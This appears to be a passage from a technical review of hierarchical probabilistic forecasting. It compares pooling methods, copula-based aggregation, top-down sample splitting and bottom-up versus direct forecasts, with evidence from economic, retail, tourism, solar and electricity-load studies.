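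A demand forecast and a stocking plan can have the same total but split it differently. Suppose management says that the total for the two stores, with expected demands of 40 and 60, is 85. If 85 is information about total demand, the best estimates become 27.5 and 57.5, because demand at the first store is more variable and most of the drop probably occurred there. If 85 is a limit on stock, the stores should get 51.1 and 33.9 units, because in Hu and Kang's example running short is much more expensive at the first store. Using the demand estimates as the stocking plan would raise the expected cost from 91 to 147.

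### Mixing several forecasters' distributions

With several forecasters, the operator has to combine their distributions as well as sum across nodes. The usual method is the linear pool, which takes a weighted average of the probabilities that the forecasters give to each outcome. Drawing an outcome from the pool is equivalent to picking a forecaster at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and drawing from that forecaster's distribution.

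If each forecaster supplies a joint distribution, which says how likely every combination of regional loads is, pooling gives the same total before or after summing:

$$
P_{\text{pool}}\Big(\sum_i y_i \le t\Big) \;=\; \sum_j v_j\,P_j\Big(\sum_i y_i \le t\Big),
$$

where $P_j$ is forecaster $j$'s distribution and $v_j$ the weight on it. In practice, forecasters often supply joint distributions as scenarios, each with a load for every node. The operator can put A's and B's scenarios into one file and add up the nodes in each scenario, or do the adding first. The list of totals is the same.

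Pooling forecasts separately at each node loses the dependence between nodes. Suppose forecast A has a mean of 0 at each of two nodes and forecast B has a mean of 4 at each, all with a variance of 1 and with errors independent between nodes. A's total then has a mean of 0 and B's has a mean of 8, each with a variance of 2. Pooling these totals with equal weights gives a mean of 4 and a variance of $2 + 4^2 = 18$.

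If the operator pools at each node instead, each node has a mean of 2 and a variance of $1 + 2^2 = 5$. Adding the nodes as if they were independent gives the total a variance of 10. This assumes a 50 percent chance that A is right about one node and B about the other, which neither forecaster's view supports. The missing 8 comes from the covariance between the nodes, which is 4 and counts twice in the variance of a sum. An operator who pooled at each node but kept the correlation of 0.8 that the disagreement creates would also get 18.

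Assuming independence causes a much larger error in a large network. With 100 nodes, A's total has a mean of 0 and B's has a mean of 400. Pooling the joint distributions gives a standard deviation of about 200, while pooling node by node and assuming independence gives about 22. The second method's 90 percent interval is roughly 163 to 237, which excludes both forecasters' predictions of the total.

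### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

The operator can average the forecasters' quantiles instead of their probabilities. At one node in the example, A's 95 percent quantile is 1.6 and B's is 5.6, so their average is 3.6. Doing this at every probability level gives a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. The linear pool has the same mean, but its variance is 5 and it has two peaks, one near each forecaster's prediction. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows that quantile averaging preserves the shape of the forecasters' distributions whenever they differ only in location and scale.

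Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, proved that a simple average of probabilities (the linear pool) and a simple average of quantiles always have the same mean, and that the quantile average has the lower variance. They also compared the methods on forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average did better both when the linear pool was too narrow and when it was too wide. According to *Forecast combinations*, Busetti (2017) found that the quantile average also did better when the individual forecasts had large biases.

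The evidence for averaging quantiles is less favourable when the forecasts are experts' judgments. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, examined 49 studies in which experts gave quantiles for uncertain quantities. Averaging their quantiles gave the most informative distributions, but a statistical test would reject the accuracy of those distributions at the 5 percent level in 28 of the studies, and at the 0.1 percent level in 15.

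A likely reason for the difference is how well the individual distributions reflect the size of the forecasters' errors. Suppose two forecasters have independent errors with a variance of 1, and both report that variance. The average of their forecasts has an error variance of 0.5. The quantile average has a variance of 1 and the linear pool has a variance of 1.5 on average, so both are too wide, the pool more so. If the true variance is 4 but both forecasters still report 1, the average forecast has an error variance of 2. The quantile average still has a variance of 1, which is now too narrow, while the pool has a variance of 3 on average.

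*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) gives the same warning about forecasters who understate their uncertainty, and proposes a compromise between the two averages. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) lists several non-linear pools, which combine the probabilities and then reshape the result. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that, under certain conditions, taking medians of probabilities is equivalent to taking medians of quantiles.

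The order of summing can still matter when forecasts are combined by averaging their quantiles. In the two-node example, with independent nodes, the total has a variance of 2 whether we average quantiles at the nodes and then sum, or sum first and then average the quantiles of the totals. But suppose A's standard deviations are 1 and 3 at the two nodes and B's are 3 and 1. Averaging at the nodes gives a standard deviation of 2 at each, so the total has a variance of 8. Summing first gives each forecaster's total a variance of 10, and averaging the quantiles of those totals keeps it at 10.

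### Pooling components as if they were forecasters

In *Forecast Densities for Economic Aggregates from Disaggregate Ensembles* (2010; journal version 2014), Ravazzolo and Vahey used the linear pool to forecast US consumer price inflation from 16 components, such as food, petrol and health care. For each component, they built a probability forecast from its own history and shifted it by the component's average past gap from overall inflation. They then treated the 16 shifted distributions as forecasts of overall inflation and pooled them, giving more weight to those that had done better.

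This replaces adding with mixing, which Ravazzolo and Vahey acknowledge can overstate the variance. Suppose inflation is the average of two components that follow identical models, with shocks of variance $\Psi$. If the shocks are independent, inflation has a variance of $0.5\Psi$, but pooling the two distributions gives $\Psi$. They accept this because they expect every component model to be wrong in some way, which makes the usual rules for adding distributions unreliable too.

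The table shows how well the method forecast one quarter ahead from 1990 to 2009. The log score is the average logarithm of the probability density that the forecasts gave to the actual outcomes, so higher is better.

| Method | Log score | Typical point error, relative to two-lag model |
|---|---|---|
| Pool of 16 components | 0.064 | About 1.13 |
| Moving-average model of the change in inflation | −0.095 | About 1.13 |
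| Two-lag model of inflation | −0.465 | 1.00 |

The pool gave the actual outcomes about 1.7 times the probability density that the two-lag model did, even though the pool's point forecasts were about 13 percent less accurate. The two-lag model failed three of four calibration tests, while the pool failed none at the 5 percent level. The pool's advantage over the moving-average model was smaller and significant only at the 10 percent level. Since both comparison models were models of total inflation, the results don't show whether pooling the components was better than adding their distributions properly.

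### Restoring the links between nodes

To add distributions properly, the forecaster needs to know how the components move together. A copula supplies this separately from the forecasts for each node. Sklar's theorem states that any joint distribution $F$ of several quantities can be written as

$$
F(x_1,\dots,x_d) = C\big(F_1(x_1),\dots,F_d(x_d)\big),
$$

where $F_i$ is the distribution of quantity $i$ alone and the copula $C$ describes how their ranks go together. The forecaster can therefore keep each node's forecast and estimate only $C$ from past data.

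One simple way to apply a copula is to reorder samples. For each past evening, the forecaster notes where each region's actual load fell within that evening's forecast distribution, and ranks these positions from lowest to highest. Then the forecaster draws samples for tomorrow from each region's forecast and arranges them in the same order as the past ranks. With four past evenings, it could look like this:

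| Past evening | North's rank | South's rank | North's sample | South's sample | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 55 | 38 | 93 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 58 | 36 | 94 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 62 | 46 | 108 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 67 | 42 | 109 |

The regional forecasts haven't changed, but the totals now reflect that the two regions tend to be high on the same evenings. Sorting both columns instead would give 91, 96, 104 and 113, the same as adding the quantiles. Shuffling them at random would treat the regions as independent.

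The ranks have to come from where each past load fell within its forecast distribution, not from the loads themselves. Two regions' loads are both higher in winter, but a good forecast already allows for that. The forecast for the total needs to reflect whether the regions' loads tend to miss their forecasts in the same direction.

In *Hierarchical Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity Demand with Smart Meter Data*, Ben Taieb, Taylor and Hyndman (2020) used reordering on 1,578 household meters in England's East Midlands and 55 totals above them. A single copula for so many noisy households would be very hard to estimate, so they estimated a small one at each total, covering only the nodes directly below it. In a network with two substations per region, for example, they would link North's substations, then South's, and then North with South. They also shifted the households' distributions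 so their means matched forecasts reconciled by MinT. They found that the small copulas were enough to make the whole set of distributions coherent.

Other methods handle the links differently. *Reconciliation of probabilistic forecasts with an application to wind power* (Jeon, Panagiotelis and Petropoulos, 2018) reconciles probability forecasts across time periods. Hu and Kang note that one such approach sorts every node's samples before reconciling them, which treats the nodes as moving together perfectly. *Joint Bottom-Up Method for Probabilistic Forecasting of Hierarchical Time Series* (Bertani, Satopää and Jensen, 2020) models the components jointly, so it needs no separate linking step. A forecaster can also simulate a shared cause. If 50 weather scenarios each give a load for every region, adding the regions within each scenario gives 50 possible totals that already include the effect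 of weather.

### A fleet of solar sites

Grid operators often buy forecasts for individual solar sites from outside vendors, who don't say how the sites' errors are related. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting and Operations Through Probabilistic Forecast Aggregation* (Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues, 2025) compares a copula with both simple assumptions on 751 solar sites in the central United States. Each site had a day-ahead forecast of 99 quantiles for every hour.

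They used a Gaussian copula, which takes its pattern of dependence from a multivariate normal distribution. They converted each past outcome into its position within the site's forecast distribution, and then into the matching value of a standard normal distribution. They calculated the correlations between sites from these values. To forecast a new hour, they drew correlated normal values for all 751 sites, converted them back into megawatts using each site's quantiles, and added up the sites. Repeating this many times gives a distribution for the fleet's total.

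They estimated the correlations from 11 months of 2019 and tested the method on the remaining month. Coverage is the percentage of hours in which the interval contained the actual total, so it should match the interval's stated percentage. The widths are presumably in megawatts.

| Method | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width | Coverage of 60% interval | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
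| Independent sites | 13.7 | 874 | 7.3 | 440 |
| Summed quantiles | 97.2 | 14,727 | 80.2 | 7,404 |
| Gaussian copula | 78.2 | 7,438 | 50.4 | 3,849 |

Assuming independence worked very badly, because clouds and errors in weather forecasts affect many sites at once. Adding the quantiles gave intervals that were too wide, with 100 percent coverage between 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. at every level. The copula's intervals were half as wide but covered too few outcomes. Moradi and colleagues attribute this to the site forecasts, which were already too narrow early and late in the day. A copula links the site forecasts but can't correct errors in them. Around 3 p.m. the copula's coverage was close to zero.

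The copula's advantage over summed quantiles is less clear than it looks from the interval widths alone. Its 90 percent interval had nearly the same width and coverage as the 60 percent interval from summed quantiles. At the 90 percent level, summed quantiles came closer to the intended coverage, at 7 points too high compared with 12 points too low for the copula. At the 60 percent level the copula was closer, with an error of 10 points compared with 20. Correcting the site forecasts first would be a fairer test of the copula.

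### Splitting samples from the top down

Forecasters can also start with a distribution for the total and split it, which avoids building the total from thousands of noisy parts. *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down* describes e2eTD, a method for retailers that directly forecasts only about 0.3 percent of the series, which are large totals such as a department's sales in one store. The method reconciles these forecasts, draws samples, and splits each sampled total among the products below it.

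The splits are random, with probabilities based on past sales. If a sample says that two products will sell $z$ units together, the chance that the first sells $j$ of them is

$$
p_j = \frac{\pi(j,\,z-j)}{\sum_{k=0}^{z}\pi(k,\,z-k)},
$$

where $\pi$ is the estimated joint distribution of the two products' sales, with a copula linking them. For example, suppose the products' sales are independent and follow Poisson distributions, and the first sells twice as much on average. If the sampled total is 2, the first product gets both units with probability 4/9, one unit with probability 4/9 and none with probability 1/9. Fixed proportions would give it 1.33 units every time.

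For larger groups, the method splits sales repeatedly. It divides the sales of 416 hobby products between two groups of 208, then divides each group's sales between two groups of 104, and so on down to single products. The products' sales in each sample still add up to the total they came from, so summing the products' samples gives coherent distributions at every level.

The test data were the Walmart sales from the M5 forecasting competition, with 30,490 combinations of product and store, and sales from the Ecuadorian supermarket chain Favorita, with 161,480. Both tests covered the last 28 days of the data. The table gives a scaled pinball loss, which measures the accuracy of nine quantiles, with lower values being better. For a high quantile, the loss penalizes sales above the forecast much more than sales below it, 39 times as much at the 97.5 percent level.

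| Method | M5, total | M5, products in stores | M5, average over levels | Favorita, average over levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic top-down | 0.074 | 0.272 | 0.164 | 0.183 |
| Products forecast separately, independent samples summed | 0.122 | 0.306 | 0.215 | 0.236 |
| Neural network for the whole hierarchy | 0.268 | 0.289 | 0.283 | 0.277 |
| Past sales on the same weekday | 0.509 | 0.310 | 0.436 | 0.196 |

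Probabilistic top-down had the lowest average loss on both datasets and would have ranked 11th of 892 teams in the M5 competition for probability forecasts. It took about 4 minutes on a laptop for M5 and 17 for Favorita. Summing independent samples was 12 percent worse than probabilistic top-down for individual products but 65 percent worse for the total, as we would expect if independence makes the total's distribution too narrow. The two methods also differ in other ways, so independence may not explain the whole gap.

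Assuming independence did much less harm in the top-down method. Replacing the copula with independent splits raised the average loss by 4.7 percent on Favorita and lowered it by 0.6 percent on M5. The method fixes the distribution of each large total before splitting it, so independent splits can't make that distribution too narrow. Skipping the reconciliation of the large totals raised the loss more, by 8.8 percent on M5 and 7.3 percent on Favorita.

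The method splits each store's departments separately, so it captures events that affect one product in every store, such as a recall, only as far as they show up in the departments' totals. That may be why the neural network did slightly better on M5 for products summed over all the stores, with a loss of 0.312 against 0.323. The method also assumes that products' shares change slowly. It gives recent sales more weight, but it cannot anticipate a promotion that favours one product over others in its department.

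## Evidence from economic, retail and tourism hierarchies

In the constructed networks, either direct or summed forecasts can be much more accurate. In real hierarchies the difference is often smaller, and which method is more accurate can change with the level, the period and the error measure.

### The euro area and its member countries

The European Central Bank sets interest rates for the whole euro area, but much of the data comes from national statistics offices. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2000), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting in the Euro Area*, tested whether it was better to forecast the area directly or to forecast each country and add up the results. They used data from 1982 to 1997 for the 11 original members to forecast GDP, industrial production, inflation and unemployment one, two and four quarters ahead. Across variables and horizons, the simplest summed method gave the most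 accurate forecasts of the total. It used an autoregression for each country, which predicted each series from its own values in the last two quarters.

The journal version, *Macroeconomic forecasting in the Euro area* (2003), also concludes that summed country forecasts were more accurate than forecasts from area-wide data. Marcellino and colleagues strongly rejected the hypothesis that the countries behaved alike enough for a model of the total to lose nothing. Adding predictors rarely helped. They suggest that a short sample and a period of great economic change favoured models with few coefficients.

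The data also suited bottom-up forecasting. Official area-wide series began only in 1993, so Marcellino and colleagues built the totals themselves by averaging the national series with fixed weights from 1997 GDP. A bottom-up forecaster therefore knew the exact weights, but would not know them exactly for the official figures.

A newer study is less conclusive. In *Nowcasting and aggregation*, Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues (2025) estimated euro-area GDP growth for the current quarter, before the official figure comes out. They used 64 economic and financial series and sentiment indicators from about 2.5 million news articles. They compared a direct estimate from area-wide data with sums of estimates for 19 countries, which came either from a separate model for each country or from a pooled model with the same coefficients for every country. The table gives root mean squared errors at the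 end of the quarter, relative to the direct estimate, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Method | 2016–2019 | 2016–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, area-wide data only | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Direct, with national data added | 0.753 | 1.685 |
| Separate model for each country, summed | 0.743 | 0.835 |
| Pooled model, summed | 2.168 | 0.663 |
| Separate models, four largest countries only | 0.807 | 0.820 |

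The pooled model was by far the worst before the pandemic and the best when the test period included the pandemic. The direct estimate's error was 0.176 in 2016–2019 and 3.366 in 2016–2022. These figures imply that the twelve quarters from 2020 to 2022 account for more than 99 percent of its squared error over the full period. The right-hand column therefore mostly reflects how accurate each method was during the pandemic. Babii and colleagues think pooling helped then because data from 19 countries give more precise coefficients than data from one, and because some small countries, such as Belgium, publish useful surveys early.

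The choice of weights mattered as much as the choice to add up national estimates, and the same estimates could beat the direct one or do much worse. In 2016–2019, two months before the end of the quarter, the separate national models had a relative error of 0.88 with weights fitted to past euro-area growth and 1.04 with each country's share of GDP. The relative error was 5.98 with weights proportional to the size of each country's latest growth rate, and these weights swing from quarter to quarter.

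The second row of the table shows a test of Hendry and Hubrich's proposal to include component data in a model of the total. Babii and colleagues conclude that area-wide data alone are enough. The results for the longer period are consistent with this, but in 2016–2019 the national data cut the end-of-quarter error by one-fourth.

### Inflation by type of product

Economists can also split inflation into categories of goods and services. In *Forecasting euro area inflation*, Hubrich (2005) compared direct forecasts of total inflation with sums of forecasts for the price index's components, using both single-series and joint models. Summing the component forecasts did not reliably improve accuracy a year ahead.

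Chalmovianský (2020) made a similar comparison for the euro area and five of its members, using large statistical models that gave every component the same predictors. Direct and summed point forecasts were about equally accurate, roughly as the theory implies, since forecasts that use the same information should add up to the direct forecast. The direct method tended to give better probability forecasts. A summed probability forecast also depends on how the components' errors are related, and errors in estimating that relationship could explain the difference.

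National detail seems to have been more useful than product detail. *A multi-country dynamic factor model with stochastic volatility* (2020) reports that models with national data forecast euro-area inflation better than models of the total, one to four quarters ahead. But those models link the countries to one another, so the result supports using national data but doesn't show that adding up separate national forecasts helps. The studies also cover different periods and use different models.

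### The cost of wind and solar power

Components are especially informative when they follow different trends. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, divided the cost of wind and solar electricity into parts and forecast each one. Some of these parts are multiplied together, but investment cost is the sum of main equipment costs and all other costs, such as installation and permits. For solar, both components have fallen by about 12 percent a year. For wind, turbine costs have fallen by about 4 percent a year, while the remaining investment costs have not fallen.

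Extrapolating a total can give too low a forecast when the costs of its components fall at different rates. Suppose a project costs 100, half of it for equipment that gets 10 percent cheaper every year and half for installation at a constant cost. The total falls by 5 percent in the first year. Extrapolating that rate for 15 years gives 46, but the equipment will then cost 10 and the installation still 50, for a total of 60. For the same reason, Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the global average cost of wind power to level off at about 35 dollars per megawatt-hour.

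They also tested their component model against simpler models of the total on held-out data, but had too few observations for the differences to be statistically significant. Their 42 national series for the non-module costs of solar moved together so closely that they contained only about as much independent information as 5 unrelated series. Any test that counts hundreds of related stores or regions as separate evidence can likewise overstate how much evidence it has.

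Because the data were inconclusive, Baumgärtner and Farmer simulated pairs of cost components and forecast their total 15 years ahead, 5,000 times. When both components fell at the same rate, the model of the total was slightly better with short histories, but its advantage disappeared with more than 25 observations. When one component fell and the other fluctuated around a constant level, the component model was better even with little data. They therefore prefer the component model for wind and consider either approach reasonable for solar. These conclusions depend on the trends continuing, which the simulation assumes.

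### Shops and supply chains

In a simulated example in *Forecasting hierarchies*, the ranking reverses between levels. One product has a rising trend, the second has a yearly seasonal pattern, and the third fluctuates around a constant value. The forecaster uses three years of monthly data to predict the fourth year. The table gives mean absolute errors.

| Method | Product A (trend) | Product B (season) | Product C (neither) | Total |
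|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 178 | 65 | 122 | 340 |
| Top-down, historical proportions | 203 | 150 | 168 | 206 |
| Reconciliation | 130 | 43 | 104 | 220 |

Top-down had the lowest error for the total and the highest for every product. The trend and the season were faint in the total, so the software chose a flat forecast for it, which made all three product forecasts flat too. Bottom-up captured both patterns but overestimated the trend. Its product errors add up to 365 and its error for the total was 340, so little of the error cancelled when the forecasts were summed. The top-down product errors add up to 521, but more than half of that cancelled in the total. Reconciliation had the best forecasts for the products and came close to the lowest error for the total. These results cover only one simulated year.

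According to *Forecasting hierarchies*, few teams in the M5 competition on Walmart's daily sales used optimal reconciliation, presumably because the hierarchy was too large to compute. The ranking of the teams is therefore weak evidence for or against the method. In the later test of probabilistic top-down on the same sales data, summing independent product forecasts reduced accuracy much more for the total than for single products.

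*Forecasting hierarchical time series in supply chains* (Mircetic, Rostami-Tabar and colleagues, 2022) studied a European brewery that supplies four big wholesalers through seven distribution centres. The brewery needed weekly forecasts, up to a year ahead, for production and replenishment. The most detailed level had 56 series, one for each combination of distribution centre, wholesaler and product type, and subtotals brought the number to 169. The researchers fitted exponential smoothing models to 104 weeks of data and tested them on the next 52. They left out top-down because the subtotals overlap and don't form a strict hierarchy.

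Mircetic and colleagues compared bottom-up, MinT and an average of the two forecasts. The average had the lowest mean absolute error. MinT's error was 0.3 percent higher and bottom-up's was 2.7 percent higher. The methods did not differ significantly on a scaled squared error, but bottom-up was significantly more biased than the average. Mircetic and colleagues recommend combining the methods, though the gain over MinT was very small and came from a single test year. Bottom-up may be good enough for a company that finds reconciliation hard to run or explain.

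They tested top-down in a simulation of 500 hierarchies, each with 13 series, eight of them components. Most of the top-down versions were competitive only for the total, and they got worse at each level below it. Bottom-up, MinT and the combinations had similar accuracy. The simulation probably favoured bottom-up because each component followed its own randomly chosen model, and separate models lose the least when components behave differently and share few shocks.

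Top-down with forecast proportions did especially badly for the components, although OTexts reports that these proportions usually work better than historical ones. One possible reason is that some simulated series drifted strongly. If the component forecasts add up to nearly zero, dividing by their sum gives extreme proportions.

### Tourism and other public datasets

*Exactness Matters for Physical Rule Enforcement* (Kim, 2026) is mainly about simulating fluids, but it includes a test on five public hierarchies covering road traffic, the Australian labour market, Australian tourism (in two versions) and Wikipedia page views. A neural network forecast every node one step at a time, using its own forecasts as inputs for later steps. Kim then adjusted the forecasts in several ways.

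The tuned top-down method moved each forecast partway towards a split by historical proportions, and Kim chose how far using a separate validation period. The last column shows results for a network that Kim trained with least squares reconciliation in place. The figures are mean squared errors relative to the unadjusted forecasts, averaged over five training runs.

| Dataset | Least squares | Bottom-up | Tuned top-down | Least squares in training |
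|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.88 | 0.83 | 1.10 | 0.83 |
| Labour | 0.87 | 0.82 | 4.00 | 0.64 |
| Tourism | 1.18 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Tourism, older version | 1.21 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Wikipedia | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

Tuned top-down quadrupled the error on the labour data and halved it on the Wikipedia data. Tuning was supposed to prevent the increase, since Kim could have left the forecasts unadjusted if that worked best in the validation period. The labour forecasts were almost as incoherent after the adjustment as before, which suggests that tuning moved them only slightly towards top-down. A slight error in the proportions can still add a lot of forecast error if it re-enters the forecast at every step. On the Wikipedia data nearly all the incoherence disappeared, so tuning seems to have led to an almost complete top-down split.

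Kim calls least squares and bottom-up the safest choices, and neither failed as badly as top-down did on the labour data. But least squares raised the error by about 20 percent on both tourism datasets. Least squares should never increase the sum of squared errors for a given set of forecasts. The errors may have grown because this guarantee doesn't cover later steps, where the network starts from different inputs.

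The most accurate method on the tourism data also depends on the horizon. Bottom-up was the most accurate when errors were averaged over all steps. At the last step, tuned top-down had the lowest error on both versions of the data, 27 and 31 percent below bottom-up's, though the results varied a good deal between training runs.

The error measure may have affected the Wikipedia result. Kim measured errors in the original units, so the largest series, including the total, dominate the average. Scaling errors to the size of each series would give more weight to the small ones, where top-down usually does worst. Results also differed by level in Nguyen and colleagues' test on Australian tourism, where MinT improved the regional forecasts but made the national ones worse.

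### Forecasts made by people

In many companies, planners forecast by judgement, and their mistakes differ from those of a statistical model. *The Sum and Its Parts* (Kremer and colleagues, 2016) identifies two biases that affect whether people should forecast a total directly or forecast its parts. People tend to make random errors, and they fail to use the correlation between the parts.

When errors are random, summing component forecasts tends to be more accurate than forecasting the total directly, because the errors partly cancel. Suppose a planner's guesses are typically off by 10 percent, and ten products each sell about 100 units. A direct guess for the total of 1,000 is typically off by 100 units. Ten separate guesses are each typically off by 10 units, and if those errors are independent, their sum is typically off by only about 32.

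Forecasting total sales directly has an advantage over summing product forecasts that ignore correlation, at least when customers switch between products. If a shop runs out of strawberry yoghurt because raspberry buyers have switched to it, a planner may raise the strawberry forecast without lowering the raspberry one, making the summed forecast too high. A planner who looks only at total yoghurt sales sees no change and avoids this mistake.

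*Forecasting hierarchies* concludes that summing product forecasts suits products that are not substitutes, while working from the total suits products that are. Statistical models gave the same result on the switched-load network. In both cases, shifts between the parts look like changes in the total to a forecaster who considers each part alone.

### Where these studies combined several forecasts

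None of these studies compared node-first with sum-first combination, although two of them combined forecasts. Babii and colleagues summed each model's national estimates and then combined the totals from three models. At the end of the quarter, the combination's error relative to the direct estimate was 0.733 in 2016–2019 and 0.717 over the longer period, so it did well in both, unlike the pooled model. They chose the three models partly for their performance in these same periods, which may make the combination look better than it is, though they report similar results with other choices.

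The order could have mattered there, because one of the three models covered only the four largest countries. Combining the forecasts for each country before summing them would have used three estimates for Germany but only two for Belgium. Babii and colleagues summed first, which treated the four-country model as a full forecast of the euro area.

Mircetic and colleagues instead combined the forecasts for each component and then summed them. With their simple average, the order makes no difference, because both sets of forecasts were coherent and had equal weights everywhere. They also tried weights based on each method's past errors at each component. These could have given a different total from weights set after summing, but they changed the mean absolute error by only 0.005 percent, so the order probably made little difference.

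### Level, correlation, noise and length of history

Direct forecasts are most competitive at the top level of a hierarchy, where they don't have to be divided among the components. In their review of earlier work, Mircetic and colleagues say bottom-up and top-down are in a "dead heat race" at that level, with bottom-up clearly ahead when all levels are considered. Li and colleagues' unemployment data fit this pattern, since no reconciled forecast of the total beat the direct one. The euro-area GDP results are an exception, because summed forecasts from national models also won at the top.

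Mircetic and colleagues related each method's errors to 19 features of the 4,000 components in their simulations. Components more highly correlated with the total tended to have lower errors with top-down and slightly higher errors with bottom-up. For a component with average features, the error was 9.9 with top-down (using the average of historical ratios) and 6.0 with bottom-up. If they measured the features in standard deviations, as seems likely, top-down would match bottom-up only at a correlation of about 1. This is a rough calculation from a linear model, but it agrees with the theory that fixed proportions work well only when components move with the total.

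Correlation between the components' errors does not necessarily favour the direct forecast, since shared surprises affect that forecast too. The euro-area results for 2020 to 2022 show that summing country forecasts can still be more accurate when every country suffers the same shock.

Top-down forecasting helps noisy components only when they share a season or trend that can be borrowed from the total, although people often recommend it for noisy components in general. In simulations by Mircetic and colleagues, components that varied more relative to their average had higher errors with every method whose errors the series' features could explain. Errors rose more with all three top-down versions that used historical proportions than with bottom-up. The simulated components had no common season or trend.

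When histories are short, it helps to estimate fewer coefficients, and pooling the components is one way to do this. Babii and colleagues simulated the choice of whether to pool, using 20 components and 50 possible predictors. The results below are mean squared errors for the total, divided by those of a pooled model, so a value above 1 means pooling was better.

| How much the components differ | Separate models, 35 periods | Separate models, 100 periods | Direct model, 35 periods | Direct model, 100 periods |
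|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.52 | 1.14 | 1.89 | 1.73 |
| Moderately | 1.06 | 0.80 | 1.57 | 1.63 |
| Strongly | 0.88 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 1.51 |

Separate models needed either a long history or clearly different components. Pooling always beat the direct model here, as Babii and colleagues prove it should under their assumptions. But on the real data for 2016–2019, pooling's error was more than twice that of the direct estimate. The proof assumes that the components are independent, which euro-area economies are not.

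Baumgärtner and Farmer also preferred a common model for countries with short data series. They calculated that a country needs at least 15 observations to make estimating its own rate of decline in non-module solar costs worthwhile. In the countries that had that many, the common rate was always within the margin of error of the national rate.

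## Evidence from electricity grids and from wind and solar power

On an electricity grid, the components can be as small as a single home. Smart meters record each home's load, so researchers can add up the loads of any number of homes and see how forecast error changes as they include more homes.

### How error falls as customers are added

Sevlian and Rajagopal (2014), in *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting on Varying Levels*, used a year of hourly readings from more than 180,000 customers of Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility. They drew random groups of 56 sizes, from one home to about 100,000, and forecast each group's total load one hour ahead. They measured the error as the root mean squared error divided by the group's average load, and fitted this curve to the results:

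$$
\text{relative error} = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_0}{W^p} + \alpha_1}.
$$

$W$ is the group's average load in kilowatts, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The fitted $p$ was about 0.9 and $\alpha_1$ was above zero, so the relative error stays above a fixed level however large the group is. If customers' errors were independent, $p$ would be 1 and $\alpha_1$ would be zero, and a group with four times the load would have half the relative error.

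The table applies the fitted constants to two of their time series models. Both use the load 24 hours earlier. The simpler one also uses the load in the last hour, and the fuller one also uses the load in the last three hours.

| Average load of the group | Simpler model, error in percent | Fuller model | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kW (about one home) | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| 100 kW | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
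| 1 MW | 3.3 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 MW | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 100 MW | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Sevlian and Rajagopal report that the two terms under the square root are equal at 2.2 megawatts for the simpler model and 11.6 megawatts for the fuller one, or very roughly 2,000 and 11,000 homes. The constants they print imply lower figures, about 1.4 and 4.5 megawatts. Small and medium businesses followed almost the same curve as homes, although the average business used nearly nine times as much electricity as the average home, so the size of the load seems to matter more than the number of customers.

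Their explanation for the floor is the same algebra that made shared errors dominate in the example of 100 substations. For $N$ customers with an average load of $\mu$, the squared relative error is roughly

$$
\frac{N(\kappa+\sigma^2) + N^2(\gamma+\delta)}{(N\mu)^2}
= \frac{\kappa+\sigma^2}{N\mu^2} + \frac{\gamma+\delta}{\mu^2}.
$$

Here $\kappa$ is the variation in customers' daily routines, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of their random departures from those routines, $\gamma$ is the covariance between two customers' departures, and $\delta$ is the model's squared error in predicting the average routine. Adding customers shrinks the first term and does not change the second. A floor therefore means that customers' departures are correlated, the model is biased, or both, and the curve can't show which.

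Weather is an obvious source of correlation, because an unexpectedly cold evening raises every home's load at once. The two models in the table had no weather inputs, so their forecasts could reflect a cold front only after it had changed the load. But unavoidable surprises can't explain all of the simpler model's 2.1 percent floor, because the fuller model forecast the same customers in the same weather and had a floor of 1.2 percent.

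The floor also rises quickly with the horizon. For the fuller model, it was about 1.3 percent one hour ahead, 5.3 percent two hours ahead and 10.9 percent four hours ahead. A different model, which used temperature forecasts to predict the whole next day, had a floor of 6.5 percent, and its two terms were equal at only 85 kilowatts, or about 80 homes. A day-ahead forecast for a thousand homes would then be almost as accurate, in percentage terms, as one for a city.

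Sevlian and Rajagopal forecast each group's total directly rather than adding up forecasts for single homes, so their results aren't evidence for bottom-up forecasting. The results do mean that percentage errors from groups of different sizes aren't comparable. A 3 percent error would be excellent for a hundred homes and poor for a large city.

### Thirteen campus buildings

In *Assessment of aggregation strategies for machine-learning based short-term load forecasting*, Feng and Zhang (2020) compared forecasting a campus's total load directly with summing forecasts for the individual buildings. They used two years of hourly load from 13 buildings at the University of Texas at Dallas and forecast the total one hour ahead. They tried ten models: three neural networks, three support vector regressions, three versions of gradient boosting (which adds decision trees in sequence, each correcting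 the last) and a random forest (which averages many decision trees).

They merged information at one of three points: by giving a model of the campus more inputs, by merging the campus forecasts of all ten models, or by forecasting each building and adding up the results. The table gives mean absolute errors as a percentage of the campus's peak load.

| Method | Average of ten models | Best result |
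|---|---|---|
| Campus directly, with weather | 1.42 | 1.05 |
| Campus directly, with building loads instead of weather | 1.55 | 1.29 |
| Campus directly, with weather and building loads | 1.29 | 0.99 |
| The same, after dropping unhelpful inputs | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| Ten campus forecasts merged | 1.34 | 1.10 |
| Building forecasts summed | – | 0.83 |

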